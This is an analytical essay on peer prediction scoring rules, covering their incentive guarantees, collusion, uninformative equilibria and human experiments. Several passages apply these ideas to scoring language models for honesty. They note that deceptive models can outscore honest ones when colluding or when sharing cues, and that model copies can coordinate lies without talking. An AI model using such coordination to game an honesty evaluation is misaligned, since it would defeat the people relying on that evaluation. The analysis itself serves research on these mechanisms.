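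Mandal and colleagues describe a similar failure in the method that subtracts chance agreement, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced and Shnayder and colleagues extended. The method estimates chance agreement from how often answers to different questions match. This estimate is poor on map platforms, where users answer questions as different as whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it serves wine. In the paper's example, 62% of people answer "yes" to each of two questions and 84% to a third. Honest people average −0.08 points across the three questions, while someone who always says "no" averages 0.15.

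The language-model expert used by Qiu and colleagues is given the question, which helps. But it learns how Alice's and Bob's answers are related from three randomly chosen earlier questions, and their answers to three biology questions may be a poor guide to how they will answer a question about law.

### Knowledge that nobody else shares

If Bob answers at random, Alice's answer contains no information about his. An expert who knows this ignores her answer, and Alice scores zero whether she is honest or not. The method therefore works only if the participants' private signals are related.

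The same problem can affect part of an answer. Suppose Alice's answer has two parts, X and Z, and B is Bob's answer. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(X, Z; B) = I(X; B) + I(Z; B | X)

The last term measures how much Z improves the expert's prediction of Bob's answer once the expert has read X. If only Alice knows Z and it has no bearing on Bob's answer, the term is zero. Suppose Alice and Bob both report whether a restaurant was noisy, and Alice also saw the cook drop a steak on the floor and serve it. Her average score is the same whether or not she mentions the steak, so if writing the extra sentence takes any effort, she is better off leaving it out. The same is true for the only witness to a fraud if the fraud doesn't affect anyone else's answers.

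Participants earn little for reporting information that is only weakly related to what others report. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, graders can judge an essay by its length, its writing style or the quality of its content. They always judge length correctly, writing correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. Well-written essays also tend to have good content. A grader who reports length and writing shares 0.9190 units of mutual information (in natural logarithms) with a colleague who reports all three. Adding her judgement of quality raises this only to 0.9305, though judging quality takes the more efficient graders two and a half times as much effort as judging the writing.

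Their solution is to pay graders separately for each kind of information, counting only what it adds to the kinds that take less effort. In the example, the weight on quality is about 424 and the weight on writing is about 0.56. Graders may also report the low-effort judgements, and can earn extra if they do. The method assumes that a careful grader knows what a careless one would think. For small batches of essays, the organiser must also know in advance which judgements take little effort and which take a lot.

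### Rewards that are not proportional to the score

Theorem 1 concerns average scores, so its conclusion applies directly to a participant whose reward rises in proportion to the score. Many rewards don't work this way. An employer may pay a bonus only for scores above a cutoff, and a student grader may care only about the letter grade.

Suppose Alice and Bob each believe "yes" on 10% of questions and "no" on the rest, and both believe "yes" on 6%. With a calibrated expert, a match on "yes" scores 2.58 bits, a match on "no" scores 0.09, and a mismatch scores −1.17. Alice averages 0.136 bits if she answers honestly, and −0.794 if she always says "yes" while the expert assumes she is honest. But always saying "yes" raises her share of top scores from 6% of questions to 10%, so she should do that if only scores above 2 bits earn a bonus.

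In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) ask when honesty remains the best choice for every reward that rises with the score. This requires *stochastic dominance*, which means that when the other participants are honest, an honest participant must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. They examined three widely studied methods and found that none meets this condition without strong assumptions about how signals are related. The Peer Truth Serum, one of the three, pays more for matches on rarer answers and fails in the same way as the example above. Simply paying for matches meets the condition, but only if each participant's own answer is the one she thinks others are most likely to give.

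A lottery can make any truthful method work whatever participants' attitudes to risk, provided its scores have an upper and a lower limit. The organiser rescales each score to a number between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of winning a fixed prize. A participant can then only win or lose, so she wants the highest chance of winning, which means the highest average score. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this in 2005 for people who dislike risk.

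However, the lottery adds noise. If a long text can score anywhere from −100 to +100 bits and honesty adds 2 bits on average, honesty raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point. The logarithmic score also has no lower limit unless the expert must give every answer some minimum probability.

Zhang and colleagues measure this loss by *sensitivity*, how much the average score rises with effort relative to the random variation in scores. Splitting the questions into groups and running a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost sensitivity. They also propose a new method for two-answer questions, *enforced agreement*, in which the organiser decides in advance how many "yes" and "no" answers each participant's report will contain. If Alice says "yes" too often, a program changes randomly chosen "yes" answers to "no", so she gains nothing by overusing the popular answer.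 In their tests on two-answer questions, enforced agreement was more sensitive in most settings than the other methods that meet the condition, but it doesn't meet the condition when there are more than two answers.

Training can also break the proportional link. Qiu and colleagues rank the answers to each question by score and train on the highest and the lowest. The training signal then depends on which answers rank first and last, not on their average scores, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case.

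### Why two participants always tie

In the yes-or-no example, Alice and Bob earned the same average score even when Alice knew more, despite the one-way pattern with which Qiu and colleagues explain their method. The tie doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. It arises with any expert whose probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that all its predictions follow from a single joint distribution over both answers. If A is Alice's answer and B is Bob's, then

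log [P(B | A) / P(B)] = log [P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))] = log [P(A | B) / P(A)]

The left side is Alice's score with Bob as the target, and the right side is Bob's score with Alice as the target. The two are equal on every question, even if the expert's probabilities are wrong. Two participants therefore always tie, however much more one of them knows. This follows from the formula, but Qiu and colleagues do not report it.

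A third participant can break the tie, as Dan did earlier, but not always in favour of the participant who knows more. Alice and Bob earn the same amount from each other, so their ranking depends only on which of them better predicts Dan. If Bob's answer is a vaguer or noisier version of what Alice knows, an honest Alice does at least as well as Bob, by the data processing inequality. But she can lose if Bob and Dan make the same mistakes. Suppose Alice is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 80% of the time, but Bob and Dan agree on 90% of questions. Alice then earns 0.222 bits for predicting Dan and Bob earns 0.531, so Bob ranks above her.

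An incoherent expert can also break the tie. A language model makes its predictions from separate prompts, so they may be inconsistent with each other. It might raise Bob's "yes" from 50% to 68% after reading Alice's "yes", but raise Alice's only from 50% to 60% after reading Bob's. Alice would then earn 0.44 bits and Bob 0.26. The gap could come from a real difference in how much they know or from the length or style of their answers, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

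The third possibility is the self-comparison in Algorithm 1 as printed, where each participant also serves as its own target. A coherent expert who has just read an answer gives an identical copy a probability of 1, so the score is −log P(A), which measures how surprising the answer was. In the circle puzzle, if the expert knew how many students gave each answer, the self-comparison score would be 3.8 bits for "4", 0.7 bits for "3", and 7.8 bits for a wrong answer that only one student gave. With free text, this rewards long or unusual answers. Algorithm 2 leaves out the self-comparison, so two participants with a coherent expert tie again.

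Qiu and colleagues report that their score often separates an honest model from a deceptive one with only two participants. If they left out the self-comparison, the separation must come from incoherence in the expert's predictions, a case the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't cover.

### Incentives and measurements

Theorem 1 is about incentives, meaning what a participant would learn to do if trained on the score, or would choose if it were trying to score well. Incentives depend on how two strategies would score for the same participant. The score can also be used to measure participants as they are, usually by comparing them with one another. A score that gives the right incentives can still rank participants in the wrong order.

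Suppose Alice is right 95% of the time but lies on a tenth of the questions, chosen at random. Dan is always honest but right only 60% of the time. Bob, who is honest and right 80% of the time, is the target for both, and Carol knows everybody's habits. Alice averages 0.139 bits and Dan 0.010. Alice still has an incentive to be honest, because she would average 0.222 bits if she stopped lying. But anyone who used the scores to judge which of the two is more honest would wrongly pick Alice over Dan.

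Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from the theory alone, one would expect the evaluation to work only for models trained on the score. They use it on other models because training ordinary Llama models on the score seemed to change them little, which they take as a sign that the score may also work for models not trained on it.

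## How coordinated answers can score well

According to Theorem 1, a participant cannot gain by lying while everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives participants higher scores than the honest one. Both claims depend on how Qiu and colleagues define a strategy. Under their definition, each participant turns her own private signal into a report without talking to the others or consulting anything they can also see. She may toss a coin to decide what to report, but only she can see the result.

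The proof needs this restriction because it uses the data processing inequality. If Alice's and Bob's reports are linked only through their private signals, lying or withholding can only weaken that link. A coin that both can see adds a second link, which can be much stronger. Qiu and colleagues name collusion as a limitation of their theorems and leave it to further research.

### Four ways for two participants to answer

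In the yes-or-no example, Alice and Bob are each right 80% of the time, and their beliefs agree 68% of the time. The table shows the average score each gets, in bits, when both follow the same plan.

| What Alice and Bob both do | Carol always assumes honesty | Carol has learned their habits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Say the opposite of what they believe | 0.096 | 0.096 |
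| Always say "yes" | 0.444 | 0 |
| Follow a coin toss that both can see | 0.444 | 1 |

When both are honest, Carol's assumption is correct, so there is nothing more for her to learn and the two figures are the same.

When Alice and Bob both flip their answers, the answers still match whenever their beliefs match, which is 68% of the time. If Carol assumes they are honest, she is wrong about what they believe but right about how often they agree, and only the agreement affects the score. Learning that they both flip their answers doesn't change her predictions. Alice loses 0.391 bits if she alone flips her answers, but nothing if Bob flips his too.

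If Alice and Bob always say "yes" but Carol assumes they are honest, she gives Bob's "yes" a probability of 50% before reading Alice's answer and 68% afterwards. Because Bob always says "yes", Alice scores log₂(0.68/0.50), or 0.444 bits, every time. Once Carol knows the habit, she predicts "yes" with certainty from the start, so Alice's answer can't improve the prediction and Alice scores zero.

In the last row, Alice and Bob both say "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. Their answers always match, so Alice again scores 0.444 bits if Carol assumes honesty. If Carol knows about the coin but can't see it, she gives "yes" and "no" 50% each for Bob's answer until she reads Alice's. Her probability for Bob's actual answer then rises from 50% to 100%, so Alice scores 1 bit, about ten times the honest score. Carol's learning removes the gain from always saying "yes" but more than doubles the gain from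 using the coin.

Mathematically, the coin is one more signal that Alice and Bob share. If they could report both their beliefs and the coin, they would score an average of 1.096 bits by the chain rule. Free text lets them report both. Suppose they start each answer with one of 1,024 stock phrases, taken from a random list that only they have. An expert who knows about the habit but doesn't have the list would credit each of them with 10 extra bits per answer, even if the rest of the text were honest.

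A shared falsehood can also score better than a shared truth. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and Carol puts the probability that Bob will answer "Canberra" at 80% before reading Alice's "Canberra" and 90% afterwards. Alice earns 0.17 bits. If both say "Melbourne" instead, Carol's probability for Bob's answer might go from 1% to 20%, and Alice would earn 4.3 bits. This problem remains even if Carol learns that Alice and Bob always lie. If there are ten equally tempting wrong answers and Alice and Bob always choose the same one as each other, each still earns 3.3 bits, because Carol can't tell which one it will be until she reads the first answer.

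The language-model expert used by Qiu and colleagues falls between the two columns, because it may not detect the participants' habits in the three earlier questions it is given.

### Uninformative equilibria

Always saying "yes" is an uninformative equilibrium when Carol assumes honesty. If Bob does it, Alice averages 0.444 bits by joining him and −0.100 by answering honestly. In a larger group, she does better by joining once about 26% of the others always say "yes". She does better by flipping her answers than by answering honestly only if more than half of the others flip theirs.

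Shnayder and colleagues call such equilibria the long-standing Achilles heel of peer prediction. Payment might lead people who would have been honest without it to misreport. In the simplest setting, where two people each answer the same yes-or-no question once, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Kamble and colleagues credit this finding to Jurca and Faltings.

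A method therefore needs other evidence of how people are answering, such as the forecasts in the Bayesian Truth Serum. An expert can instead get this evidence from earlier answers, which is why always saying "yes" scores zero in the table.

Payment size also affects which equilibrium participants reach. Shnayder and colleagues cite a study that used replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more become more common. In the study, honesty was significantly more stable under methods that paid honesty more than the alternatives. Training a model on the score should work similarly, because it makes high-scoring answers more frequent even if nobody intends to coordinate.

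### A clique against a better answerer

Participants can also benefit from coordination without lying. Suppose Bob and Dan get their answers from the same website, which is right 80% of the time, and honestly report what they read. Alice does her own research and is right 95% of the time. Carol knows all this and her probabilities are correct.

Carol can predict Dan's answer exactly from Bob's, so Bob earns 1 bit with Dan as the target. He earns 0.222 bits with Alice as the target, for an average of 0.611 bits. Dan's average is the same. Alice earns 0.222 bits with each of them as the target, so she comes last although she is right most often.

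More researchers like Alice would help, because two people who are independently right 95% of the time earn 0.547 bits from each other. But it takes four of them to outscore Bob and Dan, and 23 to outscore ten people who use the website. If the independent researchers are right only 80% of the time, no number of them is enough. Each earns 0.096 bits from every other person, while each website user earns the same amount from each researcher and one bit from every other user.

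The clique's advantage over Alice grows if its members ignore the question. If Bob and Dan answer according to the same private coin toss, each scores 1 bit from the other and nothing from Alice, an average of 0.5. Alice averages zero because her answers don't help predict the coin toss.

An organiser who knew that Bob and Dan used the same website could leave out the comparison between them. All three participants would then average 0.222, and adding more independent participants could separate their scores. But the organiser would need to know where people get their answers, which a clique has good reason to hide.

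### Why honesty cannot always earn more than relabelling

The tie between honesty and flipping in the table extends beyond the log score. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the organiser doesn't know the prior, no truthful method can always reward honesty strictly more than every permutation strategy, except trivial methods in which an honest report doesn't depend on the private signal.

The proof compares situations that look identical to the organiser. Suppose 70% of diners in one town find their restaurant noisy, and everyone reports this honestly. In a second town, the diners' experiences are reversed, so 30% find their restaurant noisy, but everyone reports the opposite of what they experienced. The organiser receives the same pattern of reports from both towns, so it has to pay the same amounts.

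Under any scoring method, flipping must score at least as well as honesty in at least one of the two towns. If honesty scored higher in both, honest diners in the first town would outscore flippers there. Those flippers send the same reports as honest diners in the second town, so honest diners in the first town would also outscore honest diners in the second. The same argument starting from the second town gives the opposite result, which is a contradiction. With more than two possible answers, the argument may need several relabelled towns, but repeating any relabelling eventually leads back to the first town, so the same contradiction follows.

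An organiser who knows that most restaurants are noisy can tell the towns apart, so honesty and flipping don't have to tie. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier method, which they developed with Katrina Ligett, for two-answer questions. It uses the prior to pay participants strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other.

How much this matters depends on why people would lie. Kong and Schoenebeck consider permutation strategies unnatural and risky, and point out that they take as much effort as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues add that these strategies require coordination and have no benefit over telling the truth. In the yes-or-no example, someone who flips their answers, expecting others to do the same, could lose 0.391 bits and can gain nothing.

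This argument assumes that participants care only about their payments. Shnayder and colleagues make that assumption explicitly and exclude, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. If several reviewers share that motive, they can lie together without reducing their payments, so even a small outside benefit makes lying worthwhile. Two copies of a language model with the same instruction to lie can coordinate their lies without agreeing on a plan.

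### Scoring across many questions

Shnayder and colleagues use four questions to illustrate Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, which subtracts chance agreement. Alice answers A and B, and Bob answers B, C and D. B is the "bonus" question, on which they earn a point for agreeing, and the others are "penalty" questions. Suppose both say "yes" to B, Alice says "no" to A, and Bob says "no" to C and "yes" to D. They earn a point for B but lose half a point on average because Alice's answer to A matches one of Bob's two penalty answers, so their average score is half a point.

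Participants must not know which question is the bonus. If they did, they could always earn the full point by both saying "yes" to it and giving opposite answers to everything else. They should also see the questions in different random orders. Otherwise they could agree to say "yes" to every odd-numbered question.

A method by Yuqing Kong also gives questions in batches. As the economist Robin Hanson describes it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as there are at least twice as many questions as possible answers (four questions if the answers are yes or no). Honesty is strictly best if at least one other person is honest. Participants may have different priors, but they must not communicate, and their evidence must be independent from one question to the next and follow the same pattern.

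Kong's payment uses a table of how often each pair of answers occurs. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It is zero if one person's answers are unrelated to the other's, and noisy or careless answers move it towards zero. The organiser calculates the determinant separately for each half of the batch and multiplies the two results, so the average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the underlying probabilities. For honest answers in the yes-or-no example, that determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.09.

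The next table compares both methods. The cue in its last row could be anything visible in the question that applies to half the questions, such as whether a photograph is wider than it is tall.

| What Alice and Bob both do | Average points, Dasgupta and Ghosh | Average payment relative to honesty, Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.18 | 1 |
| Say the opposite of what they believe | 0.18 | 1 |
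| Always say "yes" | 0 | 0 |
| Say "yes" to odd-numbered questions, in separately shuffled orders | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a cue visible in the question | 0.50 | 7.7 |

Both methods remove the advantage of always saying "yes", and shuffling defeats plans that depend on the order. But participants can still score well by following a visible cue, because both methods reward answers that always match on the same question and match only half the time on different questions.

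Rewarding only exact matches can also discourage honesty when questions have more than two answers. If students grade an essay from 1 to 5, someone who would give it a 4 should expect some classmates to give it a 3. Shnayder and colleagues solve this with the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, which identifies pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, such as 3 and 4. Participants earn a point if their answers to the same question form such a pair, and lose a point if their answers to separate penalty questions do.

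Under this rule, no joint strategy scores higher than honesty, and answering without looking at the question scores strictly lower. These guarantees again assume that participants have no shared cue. The rule also can't distinguish between answers that tend to occur alongside the same other answers. If "monkey" and "ape" are such a pair in an image-labelling task, a participant can write "ape" for both without lowering their expected score. Shnayder and colleagues checked the grades on 104 questions from online courses and found that only about half of the questions were free of such overlaps.

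If the organiser has to learn from the reports which pairs are positive, the number of questions needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. Going from two possible answers to five multiplies the number of questions by about 16, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by four.

Kamble and colleagues ask less of each participant, who can answer as few as one question, as long as there are many similar questions overall. They pay for matching answers, and pay more for answers that pairs of people rarely agree on. They compare honesty only with equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, so the comparison leaves out a small clique coordinating in an otherwise honest population.

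### Paying less for unanimity

In papers published in 2007 and 2009, Jurca and Faltings tried to design payments that resist collusion. Shnayder and colleagues credit them with a three-peer design that removes uninformative equilibria in which nobody randomises. Comparing an answer with several others gives the organiser more information than checking whether it matches just one.

A simplified scoring rule shows how this can help. Four people answer the yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. A person earns 1 point for agreeing with exactly two of the other three, 0.1 points for disagreeing with all three, and nothing otherwise. When the others are honest, an honest answer averages 0.34 points and a lie averages 0.19. If everyone always says "yes" or follows the same coin flip, they all earn nothing. One person who gave the opposite answer would earn 0.1 points,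 so these plans are no longer equilibria.

But the group can coordinate to score well under the new rule. If three people always say "yes" and the fourth always says "no", the three earn 1 point each and the fourth earns 0.1. Nobody gains by changing their answer, and the average is 0.78 points, more than twice the average for honest answers. The four can take turns saying "no" to share the points equally.

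According to Kong and Schoenebeck, Jurca and Faltings designed payments that reward honesty strictly more than other non-randomised strategies, but left open whether this holds for randomised ones. The organiser must also know the prior to set these payments, so they can't be used for many of the questions peer prediction is meant for.

### Occasional checks and known honest participants

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown criticised these methods on more basic grounds. As Shnayder and colleagues summarise the criticism, participants may be able to coordinate on a source of information that the organiser never intended them to use, and these coordinated answers can score higher than honest ones. Gao and colleagues propose checking a random fraction of the reports against ground truth.

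Suppose Bob follows a coin that Alice can also see, and Carol assumes that both are honest. Alice averages 0.444 bits by following the coin and −0.100 by answering honestly, a difference of 0.544. The organiser checks 5% of her answers and pays a bonus for each checked answer that is correct. Honest answers are right 80% of the time and coin tosses 50% of the time, so honesty raises her chance of earning a bonus on each answer by 5% × 0.3, or 1.5 percentage points. She does better by being honest only if the bonus exceeds 36 bits, about 380 times the average score when everyone is honest.

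At that point, nearly all of her reward comes from the checks. Part of the bonus is needed only because the peer-prediction score rewards the coin. Without that score, the bonus would only have to make up for the effort of answering properly.

Participants must not be able to tell which questions the organiser can check, or they can answer those honestly and follow the coin on the rest. This is hard to prevent if the organiser has answers only to the easier questions.

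Participants known to be honest can take the place of an answer key. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls them "truth speakers" and suggests waiting for their answers before paying everyone else. If Alice's target is always a truth speaker who is right 80% of the time, it no longer matters what the rest of the group has agreed on. She averages 0.096 bits if she is honest. If she follows the coin, she averages −0.100 bits, or zero if Carol knows about the coin.

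The organiser needs many truth speakers. If everyone else follows the coin and Carol assumes honesty, truth speakers have to be the targets in about 74% of Alice's comparisons before she does better by being honest. A few are enough if the organiser uses only truth speakers as targets, but then participants earn nothing for information unrelated to what the truth speakers know. Somebody also has to establish that the truth speakers are honest.

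### Large and varied pools

A clique's advantage shrinks as the pool grows if the clique stays the same size. Suppose everyone is right 80% of the time and two people share a source. Each of the two averages 0.196 bits in a pool of ten and 0.105 in a pool of a hundred, while everyone else averages 0.096 in either pool. If the clique grows with the pool, its advantage remains. When 10% of a very large pool shares one source, its members average about 0.19 bits, almost twice the average for the others.

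Adding more participants therefore helps only if they get their answers independently. Theorem 2 has the same restriction on strategies as Theorem 1. It applies when participants disagree about how answers are related, but not when they coordinate their answers.

Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for a guarantee that the score can withstand a certain number of colluding participants. Similar guarantees exist in Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of computer systems that keep working when some of their parts send false messages. Qiu and colleagues have not proved one for the score, and in some of their tests deceptive models outscored honest ones once at least half of the group was deceptive.

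### Does the truth have to be the cheapest way to coordinate?

Hanson's objection on Overcoming Bias applies to the whole family of methods, though he first made it in 2017 about a procedure that picks whichever answer is more popular than the group predicted. He argues that such methods require learning the truth to be the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. He expects them to be useful for producing standard, safe answers that people can adopt without seeming strange or ignorant. Finding true answers that contradict common opinion would require something closer to a prediction market, where people bet on a question and are paid once the outcome is known.

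He considers Kong's method a substantial advance but thinks it has the same problem, which will be much harder to overcome than the remaining technical restrictions. A student paid to grade essays can read each one carefully or just look at its length. If all the graders go by length, their grades will match almost perfectly and take a few seconds each.

Raising the payments doesn't make honest answers score better than coordinated ones. Shnayder and colleagues suggest scaling payments up to compensate people for their effort, which works against those who answer without looking at anything. But if following a shared cue earns 1 bit and answering honestly earns 0.096, multiplying both by ten increases the gap from 0.904 bits to 9.04.

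The best reply to this concern is that people need some way to settle on the same cue. Strangers who can't communicate, see the questions in different orders and don't know who their partners are may share nothing but the question. A student could base answers on an essay's length, topic, title or first letter, but gains nothing by picking a different cue from the others. Honesty is the obvious choice because the instructions ask for it. Coordination is also harder when there are many possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest this may be why uninformative strategies caused no apparent trouble in one of the experiments they cite.

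This reply depends on participants being strangers, so it is weaker for language models. Copies of the same model, or models trained on much the same text, may follow the same cue or make the same mistake without communicating. Truth speakers and random checks address Hanson's objection more directly, because they remove the reward for following a shared cue or penalize it. They do this by bringing back some of the verification that peer prediction was supposed to replace.

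## Experiments and field studies with people

Hanson's objection depends on whether people would find a shared cue and bother to follow it, which only experiments can show. Most peer prediction experiments test whether the payments change what people report. Others test whether people who report better information score higher, or whether an organiser can combine many answers into a more accurate one.

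### A game with a payment table

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested incentives with a game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games. (Gao also co-wrote the proposal for random checks in the previous section.)

In the game, children go trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at A and 70% at B, and the rest is gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one piece, then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child according to that child's claim and the others' claims. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. They kept the same two or three partners for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of their partners' past claims.

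Under the first payment rule, the clown compared each player's claim with another player's. A player earned $1.50 if both said M&M's and $1.20 if both said gummy bears. If they disagreed, the player earned $0.10 for saying M&M's or $0.30 for saying gummy bears. If the other player was honest, a player holding a gummy bear would average $0.90 by admitting it and $0.57 by claiming M&M's, so honesty was an equilibrium. But if everyone always said M&M's, each player would earn $1.50.

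The second rule paid $1.50 for matching on either candy. Gao and colleagues hoped that players would find it harder to coordinate if neither answer paid more. The third and fourth rules used designs by Jurca and Faltings that compare each answer with three others. Under the third rule, everyone giving the same answer was no longer an equilibrium, and under the fourth it paid very little.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on one answer | Games that settled on honesty |
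|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Second | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Third | $0.90 | $0.80 | none possible as an equilibrium | none |
| Fourth | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Gao and colleagues inferred these strategies with a hidden Markov model, which estimates an unseen state (here, the player's strategy) from a sequence of visible actions. A simpler method, comparing claims with candies, gave almost the same results.

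Players under the second rule had no financial reason to prefer gummy bears. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of all candy, according to the description of the game. Some players said afterwards that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

The third and fourth rules stopped most of this coordination without making players honest. Under the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to answering at random. Under the fourth, players averaged $0.57, slightly more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

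For comparison, another 411 people played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth rules. Pay wasn't the only difference between the groups, since the people playing alone also didn't see anyone else's claims. Honesty took no effort in this game, because players only had to report the candy on their screen, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play. They leave open whether it helps when an honest answer takes work.

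### Telling people that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, found the opposite effect with Prelec's method, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. They asked people whether they recognised various names, brands and scientific terms, a third of them fake. They measured untruthfulness, including carelessness, by the share of fakes that people claimed to recognise.

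In the first experiment, 133 people answered in university laboratories. The truth-serum group heard that the scoring rewarded honesty, and the top third of scorers earned $25. In the control group, a randomly chosen third earned $25, and the instructions asked for honest answers. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

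The second experiment, with 117 students online, paid people for each answer according to its score and showed them what each possible answer would have earned. The control group earned a flat 25 cents per item, and the bonus for claiming recognition was also 25 cents.

| Fake items that people claimed to recognise | Control | Control with bonus | Truth serum | Truth serum with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
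| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

In the first experiment, the control group recognised 58% of the real items and the two truth-serum groups each recognised 57%, so the truth serum didn't simply make people say "no" more often. In a later experiment with 70 people, all of whom could earn a bonus for claiming recognition, those under the truth serum claimed to recognise 21% of the fakes, compared with 52% for those who instead signed an oath to tell the truth.

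In another experiment, 114 people voted on donating $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds arts projects in the United States. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were in favour without truth-serum payments and 47% with them.

The truth serum did not correct sincere mistakes. More than half of the people under it still claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% claimed to recognise a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. The fake items are also an imperfect measure of lying, because one of them, "capacitance", is a real term in electronics.

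The scores also depended on how honest the other participants were. In the first experiment, claiming to recognise a fake scored −0.99 on average in the truth-serum group without the bonus, and denying it scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec then scored the answers of people who had received only the bonus for claiming recognition. In that group, claiming to recognise a fake scored 0.23 and denying it scored 0.08, so the truth serum would have rewarded lying more than telling the truth.

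A survey of American psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) applied the method to answers that nobody could check. It asked about ten questionable research practices, from leaving out some of a study's measurements to inventing data. Of the 5,964 psychologists who received the survey, 2,155 responded. In the truth-serum group, each respondent's score affected the size of a donation to a charity of their choice. Respondents in the control group heard only that the researchers would make a donation on their behalf.

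Admission rates were higher in the truth-serum group for nine of the ten practices. The share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though this difference could be due to chance. Only two differences were statistically significant after allowing for the ten comparisons. The share who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27% to 35%.

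John and colleagues took the higher rates as a sign of greater honesty, reasoning that people rarely confess to misconduct they haven't committed. This is plausible, but the survey has no ground truth to confirm it. The recognition experiments give it some support, because honesty there meant saying "yes" less often, while in the survey it presumably meant saying "yes" more often. A general tendency to agree or to deny can't explain both results.

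The survey is less reliable as an estimate of how common these practices are. About 65% of respondents admitted leaving out some of a study's measurements. Other researchers asked German psychologists differently worded questions and estimated the figure at below 10%. A survey in Italy found 48%.

### Understanding the rule or trusting the claim

Neither Weaver and Prelec nor John and colleagues taught people how the score worked. They told participants that an MIT professor had invented it or that it came from an article in *Science*, and that honest answers would score higher. Participants may have become more honest only because they believed this. John and colleagues could not separate the effect of the payment from the effect of asking for the truth.

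Weaver and Prelec tried to separate the two in an experiment with 27 people. The instructions didn't mention honesty or explain the payments, and participants saw only how much each answer earned. Over the whole questionnaire, they claimed to recognise 19% of the fakes, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier truth-serum group. But their rate fell as they went along and was the lowest of the three groups in the last quarter, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

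This suggests that people can learn from the payments alone. However, the payments came from fixed scores, which Weaver and Prelec had calculated from the answers of an earlier, mostly honest group. The 27 participants could not change the scores by exaggerating together, so they were in effect learning an answer key. The experiment shows that people respond to payments that favour honesty, but it doesn't test whether a group would produce such payments without being asked to be honest.

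Players in the candy game understood the payment rule better, because they had the full table in front of them and had passed a quiz. Many used this knowledge to coordinate. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show that understanding caused the difference, but telling people that honesty pays may also give everyone the same reason to expect honesty from the others, and that expectation makes honesty pay under the truth serum.

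### Whether better graders score higher

Peer prediction has an obvious use in courses where students grade each other's work. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes a trial by Radanovic and colleagues in an artificial-intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students earned extra credit for grading quizzes. Students rewarded under a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which gives more credit for matches on rarer answers, graded more accurately than those under simpler rules. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that the trial didn't show whether these students were more honest or just worked harder.

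In their own study, they measure whether each student's reward reflects how accurately that student graded. This matters if the reward counts towards a course mark, since a student who deserves a B will not accept a lottery between an A and an F just because it is fair on average.

Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students with 1 to 15 assignments. Each student honestly graded four classmates' work from 0 to 10, but some were more careful than others and some were too generous or too harsh. The researchers then compared the rewards with the squared distance between each student's grades and the true ones.

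The best rule, which was also one of the simplest, rewards students for being close to the average of the four grades that a piece of work receives. As assignments accumulated, these rewards correlated almost perfectly with accuracy. Most of the peer-prediction methods did worse than even a rule that gives one point for an exact match and nothing otherwise. Kong's determinant method, despite its strong guarantees, gave every student a reward of zero unless the researchers substantially changed the setting.

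Two methods mostly did better than exact matching, and one of them is a close relative of the mutual predictability score. It compares two students' grades x and y for the same piece of work, and their grades x′ and y′ for two different pieces:

payment = 1 + log r(x, y) − r(x′, y′), where r(x, y) = P(x, y) / [P(x) × P(y)]

The ratio r is how much more often two grades occur together on the same piece of work than on different pieces. Its logarithm is the mutual predictability score. The other two terms cancel on average if students are honest and the organiser's probabilities are right.

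How well this payment measured accuracy depended on the quality of those probabilities. When Burrell and Schoenebeck estimated one set of ratios for the whole class from the limited number of grades, the payment did poorly. It did much better when they calculated separate ratios for each pair of students, using a statistical model of how harsh and how reliable each grader was. The model came from earlier research on Coursera courses.

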